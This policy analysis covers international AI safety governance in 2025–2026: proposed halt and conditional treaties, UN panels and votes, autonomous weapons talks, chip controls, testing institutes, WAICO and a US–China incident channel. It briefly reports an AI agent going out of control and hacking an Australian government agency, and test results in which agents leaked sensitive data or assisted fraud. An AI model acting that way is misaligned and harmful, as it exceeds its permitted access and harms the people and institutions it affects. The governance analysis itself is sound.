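The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory introduced in *TIME*, is a less drastic proposal. It would let training continue until tests showed that a model was too dangerous. The treaty builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when AI reaches an agreed danger point. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in *Science*.

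*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) sets out the treaty's terms. National AI safety institutes would choose a training threshold and test every model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's internal workings. Developers might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below a set level. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. Other auditors would check security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would cover both military and civilian AI and would need both the United States and China to take part.

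Scholefield and colleagues do not name a threshold. Those in the international proposals they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The exact figure matters less in their treaty than in MIRI's because crossing their threshold leads to tests rather than a ban.

Governments could accept the conditional treaty more easily, since companies would lose nothing until a test went badly. But the treaty depends on those tests. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be ambiguous, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. One suggestion in the review is to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can complete the steps with a model's help.

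National institutes would also have to trust one another. An American institute might clear a model that its Chinese counterpart considered dangerous, and the treaty has no council to settle the disagreement. Each government would be responsible for pausing its own companies when a pause would hurt them most.

The MIRI drafters mainly object to waiting because a pause would get harder to enforce. More countries would own large numbers of chips, some might build secret data centres, and inspectors would have to control the use of dangerous models as well as the training of new ones. The two treaties could still share many of the same mechanisms, because both need governments to know who has large numbers of chips and what they are training. A conditional treaty could therefore prepare for a halt even if its tests never triggered one.

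### Costs, political will and the effect of delay

The drafters acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that many policies gain political support suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss. The drafters propose starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. The early steps are realistic, though the two governments have so far agreed to far less than the full treaty. Even after those steps, binding limits would be hard to agree on, because they would require the United States to give up its technological lead and China to give up trying to overtake it.

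Critics could object that a treaty that tracks researchers and puts chips in a few inspected buildings would help authoritarian governments. The drafters accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. Their reply is more convincing about private companies than about smaller countries, which would depend on two governments for access to chips and have no vote on the rules.

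The agreement would also mean giving up the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Existing models and specialised tools would remain, but specialised fields would lose any gains from better general models. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, justifies the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a short pause would be enough, has much less reason to agree. AI companies hope to automate alignment research, which could shorten the halt. The drafters doubt this would work, because the first systems able to do the research might be misaligned or might not solve the problem in time.

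The most serious weakness that the treaty's proposers admit is that AI progress makes the plan less effective the longer governments take to sign it. They believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected an agreement to take another year or two. If the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about 15 months. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggested that the number might fall by a factor of 60 each year, which would shorten that time to about four months.

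The same progress makes small clusters more dangerous. A training run that took two years on 16 H100s when the draft appeared would, a year later, take about eight months at the slower rate of progress or 12 days at the faster one. The technical body could lower both limits to compensate, but inspectors already can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips. The drafters warn that if the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

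## The United Nations and binding AI rules

MIRI's draft would leave the main decisions to two governments. Nearly every state has a vote at the UN, but the UN has no binding rules on AI. Since 2025 members have set up a scientific panel that reports every year and a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make rules. The Security Council could impose rules on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Members also agree less than they used to. They adopted their first general resolutions on AI without a vote, but in November 2026 they split 79 to 57 over a non-binding Russian draft.

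### The advisory body's report

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for handling data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The experts considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one. They wrote that governments might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but they gave no criteria for judging when that had happened.

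*Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none. Those 118 governments had no part in writing standards that their citizens and companies may have to follow. This is probably the best argument for working through the UN, even though it is slow.

Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. They settled the details in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In February 2026 Guterres was still calling for a global fund, with a target of $3 billion, to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

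### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members serving three-year terms. According to AP (2026), Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Most are AI specialists. Two are American, two are Chinese, and the others include the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

The panel must publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It covers only non-military AI and may not tell governments what to do. It has no right to examine an unreleased model or a company's internal test results. The resolution gave it no budget, and the UN Secretariat has to support both the panel and the dialogue from existing resources.

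The panel finished its first report less than five months after its appointment, whereas the climate panel takes years over each assessment. The report came out days before the Geneva dialogue in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts the report's warning that solid evidence about AI may reach governments too late for them to use it. The panel can do little about this because it summarises studies that others have already completed. Its findings also lead to no decision, because the UN has no AI equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

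The United States opposed even this much, and in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the members is Russian. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. According to a United Nations press release, she based the objection on sovereignty.

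A yearly summary of research imposes no rules, so the American objection makes more sense as a refusal to take a first step towards them. American diplomats had raised a similar objection to a resolution on military AI a few months earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes their warning that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control.

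### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026 alongside AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the format, in which governments, companies and other groups meet in plenary, hear the panel's report and discuss set themes. A second dialogue will follow in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will then consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would not be binding either, but they are the closest the process comes to a negotiated result.

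UN officials in Geneva openly doubted that binding global AI rules were achievable. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE, asked about the chances of a treaty before the New York meeting, called it "difficult".

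Several of them hope to use technical standards instead. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. At the summit they launched an initiative to build a testing system around it. ITU standards are voluntary, but a government can write one into law and a buyer can insist on it, so a company that ignores a standard may lose sales. Aviation rules work partly this way. A certification scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose would need agreed tests.

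However, whoever writes the tests has a large say in what counts as safe. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the testing effort. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised. Washington is unlikely to accept even a good safety test if it had little part in designing it.

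The UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company ZTE. It has no members from the American or Chinese governments. It also has none from universities or campaign groups, some of which protested against their exclusion in an open letter. Its task is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate. It is modelled on a broadband commission that two UN agencies founded in 2010, though 2.2 billion people are still offline fifteen years later.

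### What the Assembly and the Security Council can impose

The General Assembly can only recommend action to states, except that the UN Charter lets it set the organisation's budget and divide the cost among members. Members must pay or, as at the IAEA, risk losing their vote. A two-thirds majority could therefore, in principle, make every state contribute to alignment research. But members try to agree on the budget by consensus, and the United States, which owes the largest share at 22%, would be very unlikely to accept a new charge for work it does not want the UN to do.

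The Assembly can also organise treaty negotiations, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In 2017, 122 states at a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. A majority of UN members could probably write an AI treaty the same way without the United States, but it would not cover most of the world's leading AI companies.

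The Security Council has far more power. Once it decides that something threatens international peace, it can order every UN member to cut trade or change its laws, with no need for ratification and no right to withdraw. It has already used this power to impose export controls. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. In 2006 the Council went further against North Korea. In a single vote, it took voluntary lists of sensitive goods that informal suppliers' groups had drawn up and forbade every country to sell those goods to North Korea.

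A Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). An abstention does not block a decision, so the United States could let an AI measure pass without supporting it. But a rule for developers of the most advanced models would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and either government could stop it. A permanent member that broke a rule it had accepted could also use its veto to protect itself. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to discuss each veto within ten working days, but it can only criticise. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by every permanent member.

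The Council could more plausibly restrain everyone else. The five permanent members all have reason to fear that an extremist group will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to outlaw such uses. However, many states have been slow to carry out Resolution 1540, and the Council has no inspectors to enforce it. Such a resolution also wouldn't address the danger that most concerns the MIRI drafters, that a leading developer loses control of its own system.

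The Council's meetings on AI have so far produced debate but no binding obligations. In November 2026, Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told members that attackers can now typically exploit a security weakness less than 24 hours after someone discovers it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

### American, Chinese and Singaporean positions in September 2026

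The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, took opposite positions at the Council in September 2026. According to CNews, a Russian technology news site, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation on safety, and accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead.

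American policy had been quite different two years earlier. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI.

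China's position has changed less. In Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*, Fu calls the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and, in the same remarks, urges Washington to drop its planned limits on investment in Chinese AI. Developing countries form a majority in the Assembly, and China can expect many of them to sympathise on both points. Supporting the UN also places few constraints on Beijing as long as the UN cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. China's offer to accept limits will be more credible if it names one that would slow its own companies. Meanwhile, it is building its own AI organisation outside the UN.

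Singapore made the most specific suggestion. On 26 September Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. A new institution might set common technical standards, as the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields.

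Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework. More than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, favouring binding government oversight of the most advanced models over self-regulation by companies. Singapore also signed. But nobody has yet put a draft convention before the Assembly.

A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves hard limits to later protocols. That makes it easier to sign, but the wait for limits varies widely. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only two and a half years after the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. They agreed a climate framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for industrialised countries, in 1997. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

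AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make most of the product, and fossil fuels in that much of the economy is coming to depend on it and there is no ready substitute. Finke's objection that AI moves too fast to do research first and set limits later applies fully if the wait is anything like thirteen years. But the parties to a convention could start sharing test results and incident reports at once, which would be useful even if no protocol followed.

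An AI convention's voting rule would matter more than most of its principles. Parties to the climate convention never agreed on how to vote on substantive matters, so they still decide nearly everything by consensus. The Montreal Protocol had a majority rule from the beginning. Drafters would have to settle this in the original text, since states that have a veto seldom give it up. A majority rule might also keep the United States out, and a convention without the country that designs most AI chips could hardly be called a success.

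### The vote on the Russian draft

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 members, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia, according to 72news. The plenary was due to consider it in December, and no result had been reported by 5 December.

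The draft has thirteen paragraphs. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Much of the rest concerns development, and RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, lists the topics as technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the digital divide. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft also opposes a monopoly of AI by a few countries and companies. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, but its description is consistent with critics' complaints about the text. The draft sets no safety limits and requires no testing.

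The table compares the result with earlier UN decisions on AI. The last row is a committee vote and the others are from the full Assembly.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American text on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | | |
| July 2024 | Chinese text on helping developing countries | No vote | | |
| August 2025 | Rules for the panel and dialogue | No vote | | |
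| December 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5, including the US and Russia | 5 |
| February 2026 | Members of the panel | 117 | 2 (US, Paraguay) | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 |

Sources disagree on the number of abstentions. Russian reports give 42, while EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade vote at the same meeting, so it may have repeated a figure by mistake. The difference does not affect the outcome because abstentions do not count towards the majority. If countries vote the same way in December, the draft will pass with the support of 41% of the UN's members. The same votes would fall short of the two-thirds majority that treaty conferences normally require, which would be 91 votes.

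China, India, Brazil and Mexico voted in favour, and Nakanune, a Russian news site, lists Egypt, Iran and Qatar as supporters too. The opponents included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay, and Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the EU. Many of these governments had voted for the panel in February and, unlike the United States, were not rejecting a UN role in AI.

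Their complaints were mostly about procedure. Ireland said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. During the negotiations, critics had accused Russia of opening parallel talks and of quoting selectively from the summary of the Geneva dialogue. The second charge is serious because the co-chairs of the New York dialogue are supposed to draw on the same summary when they look for common understandings, so a resolution passed beforehand would give one side's reading of it an advantage.

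The United States also objected to the content, saying the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. This was apparently a reference to open-source software, which critics thought the draft overemphasised. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that his delegation had removed the most disputed passages and had not wanted to split the membership. In his view, Western states had used procedural excuses to avoid promising help to developing countries.

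Russia has its own interest in freer technology transfer because Western sanctions bar it from buying advanced chips, but developing countries have their own case. Cuba argued that they need a real part in making and using AI and in writing its rules. Balakrishnan had said in September that any lasting system must give a stake to all states, not just those with the best models or the most money. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the New York dialogue. Funding their participation may be the cheapest of the UN's problems to solve, and it matters because a government that cannot afford to send experts to the talks is unlikely to feel bound by the decisions made there.

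### Autonomous weapons

Three days before the vote, a separate UN meeting, on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision, had shown the difficulty of negotiating by consensus. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

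About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and under the convention any one of them could block it. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

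In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Her view has some merit, since two more years of drafting could produce definitions that a later treaty would need. Meanwhile, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts.

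Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where they have a majority. In 2023 its First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia, one of the five, told the committee that the text undermined the work of the convention's own experts, according to the UN press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States did not vote against that text, but by December 2025 it had joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against the resolution on military AI, which only set up informal exchanges of views. The United Nations records that the resolution passed by 167 to 5.

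Such a majority has produced a treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. More than 110 states have since joined, including China, but not the United States or Russia.

Majority voting therefore allows a treaty to be adopted over objections, but it doesn't bind the states that object. Zaidi and Dafoe made a similar point about the veto in the Baruch Plan. A treaty without the main producers can still have some effect, because it may embarrass them and close some markets to their goods. Those pressures might be enough for weapons that armies want to sell or use alongside allies, but they would do much less to stop a company from training a dangerous model in its home country.

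Safety rules for civilian AI could be easier to agree on than this, since governments would not be giving up a weapon directly. The UN has tried to help by keeping military AI out of the panel, the dialogue and the Russian draft. But the same model can write software for a bank and plan an air strike, so a limit on its training would affect armies even if the resolution covered only civilian AI. Excluding military AI makes talks possible but leaves a large gap in anything they might produce.

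### Chip controls as a grievance

Chip controls are an even harder subject for the UN, because many members object to them. In December 2025 the Second Committee sent the UN General Assembly a draft against "unilateral economic measures as a means of political and economic coercion against developing countries", according to the committee's report. The draft concerns sanctions and trade restrictions in general, but a government that objects to American chip licensing can easily cite it. China has long made the same complaint about the export control groups.

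The grievances differ, though. Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea and Russia are under American arms embargoes, so Washington restricts their companies' access to advanced chips almost everywhere. Most of the other states that supported the Russian draft are not targets, but they have little money, electricity or expertise to use the chips they could buy. Malaysia and Singapore have the money and the data centres but are subject to the new American licensing rule.

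The Assembly could pass a resolution condemning the controls, but exporters would ignore it, and the Assembly is very unlikely to pass one endorsing them. The Security Council has the legal power to issue binding orders on exports, as it showed with North Korea, but China would veto an order to keep chips from Chinese companies and the United States would veto an order to supply them. The Council might still agree to keep large quantities of chips from terrorist groups or from a small state that both powers feared. This would usefully supplement national controls but would not resolve the main dispute.

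A framework convention with a protocol on chips looks no more promising. Supplier states would be a small minority at its meetings and would not let a majority of buyers decide who gets Nvidia's products. If they demanded a veto, developing countries would have little reason to consider the system fairer than American licensing.

The UN has more scope to widen access to computing power. Supplier governments could set some aside for universities and public agencies in poorer countries, with recipients accepting agreed safety rules and checks against diversion. A UN fund could pay for it, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for replacing CFCs. Suppliers would keep control of the chips, especially if they offered remote use of monitored data centres instead of shipping hardware. China would gain nothing from such a scheme and might oppose it. But Zambia asked for resources rather than an end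 to export controls, and a few supplier states could meet such requests without waiting for the Assembly to agree on anything else.

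## AI safety bodies outside the United Nations

Governments have begun at least five AI forums outside the UN that could grow into a safety body. A network of government institutes studies how to test AI models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has drafted a binding convention. China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold their own dialogue. None of the five coordinates chip exports or runs a fund for alignment research. Only the G20 and the US-China dialogue include both the United States and China, and neither can make binding rules.

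| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | Chips | Research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Ten members, including the US, Britain and the EU, but not China | Voluntary testing methods | No role | No shared fund |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Legal duties, once in force | No role | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia, but no G7 or EU country | Its own programmes and budget, by two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Aims to widen access to AI technology | Dues and donations, not reserved for safety |
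| Manchester Compact | The G20, including the US and China | A political agreement, by consensus | Not in the British proposal | None proposed |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both accept | Not in the announcements | None announced |

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in 2025, and the American one dropped "Safety" the same year. The network's new name fits fairly well, because its joint work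 has mostly been about how to test models rather than which models are safe enough to release.

The third joint exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, was the largest up to then. It tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which do not include the United States.

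Singapore led the half of the exercise that tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including English and Telugu. Two other models then judged whether the agents had acted safely, and people checked those judgments in their own languages.

The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, and in their best languages one model reached 57% and the other 35%. An earlier exercise on ordinary conversation had pass rates as high as 99%. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, although the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and topics. The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. A regulator could hardly rely on such verdicts to approve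 or block a model's release.

Britain led the other half, in which institutes ran two open models on existing hacking tests and varied the settings. One model's accuracy fell when testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, while the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt made almost no difference. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. A rule on dangerous capabilities would have to specify the test settings in advance, or a developer could choose ones that made its model look weaker.

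In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good testing practice. Companies do not have to follow the guide, and the network cannot demand access to a model or make a government act on a bad result. Its members' budgets are also very unequal. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China's absence matters because any agreement between the United States and China would need tests that both trusted, and Chinese researchers have had no part in choosing the network's methods, though they can read the published ones.

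### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That includes assessing and reducing risks, giving people a way to complain when AI violates their rights, and considering bans on uses incompatible with those values.

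The exemptions leave out much of what worries AI safety researchers. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without coming under the convention.

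States must apply the convention to their own public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply its principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the choices so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. In the EU, ratification therefore adds little to what companies already have to do.

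The Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If four more signatories, three of them members, ratified on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

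The delay is partly routine, since ratification can require a vote in parliament and new laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Signing improves a government's reputation, and the text is broad enough that signing alone requires few changes at home. A signature still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

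Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out. The conference will not be able to punish anyone, but it could gradually settle what counts as an adequate risk assessment, which is the most likely way for the convention to become useful for AI safety. The United States signed under the Biden administration, but President Trump opposes international control of AI, so American ratification is unlikely while he is in office.

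### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony.

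WAICO had grown to 38 signatories by November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 that had joined by August, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes, so it could share testing methods between them. None of the states that dominate the AI chip supply chain has joined WAICO.

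Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article (2026). WAICO covers only civilian AI. It aims to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks. It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. Its listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what developers may train.

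A Council of all WAICO's members makes its decisions. It must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, whereas any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block a decision. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But China is the host and the only member with leading AI companies, so the others are unlikely to outvote it on anything it cares about.

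The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that one country could then pass a decision alone, since two members would make a quorum. Under the two-thirds rule, this could happen only if the other member present abstained. An organisation of three would have little standing in any case. China ratified first, in early November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti. It is unclear whether a third country had followed by early December.

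Members will pay annual dues based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept donations from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. It could use these funds for safety research but is not required to.

Commentators disagree about what WAICO is for. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that Beijing will use it to normalize state control of information by training officials and setting standards. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as a way of bringing together aid that China already gives country by country. Her reading better fits the projects Xi has promised,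 which include training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Caster could still prove right if Chinese models and their built-in rules spread along with the aid.

Blablová also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found that users can get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. If WAICO persuaded Chinese developers to test more rigorously, the effect could be large, because people in many countries use their models. A proposal published on Völkerrechtsblog goes much further and would give WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The agreement that governments signed includes some harmonisation of standards but no monitoring of compliance.

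WAICO can do little to supply its members with chips. China has few to spare, and American rules restrict what members such as Malaysia can import. China can more easily offer free models and training.

### The Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles. People should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The fourth is that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

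Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute about AI systems that help build their successors. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

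The institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which may help more than the compact itself because few governments can test an advanced model. The leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

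The G20 has the right members to set AI safety rules, because the United States, China and the EU all belong. But it has no treaty, permanent staff or power to enforce what leaders agree, and any member can hold up a joint text. The American government has asked the G20 not to regulate AI. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Britain brought the United States and China together at its 2023 AI summit, where both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no duties. A similar text in 2027 would add little. Incident reporting is most worth negotiating, since the two countries have already agreed to a channel for incidents.

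### The US–China dialogue

According to the South China Morning Post, Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments would hold formal talks on AI. In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials discussed a way to warn each other about AI incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

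US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer compared the new arrangement to the Cold War "red phone" between the White House and the Kremlin, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. But the governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide what to report.

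In September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had gone out of control in June and hacked into an Australian government agency. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. The American government might not know until the company had investigated. A useful channel between the two governments would therefore need a rule that companies report such incidents to their own governments first.

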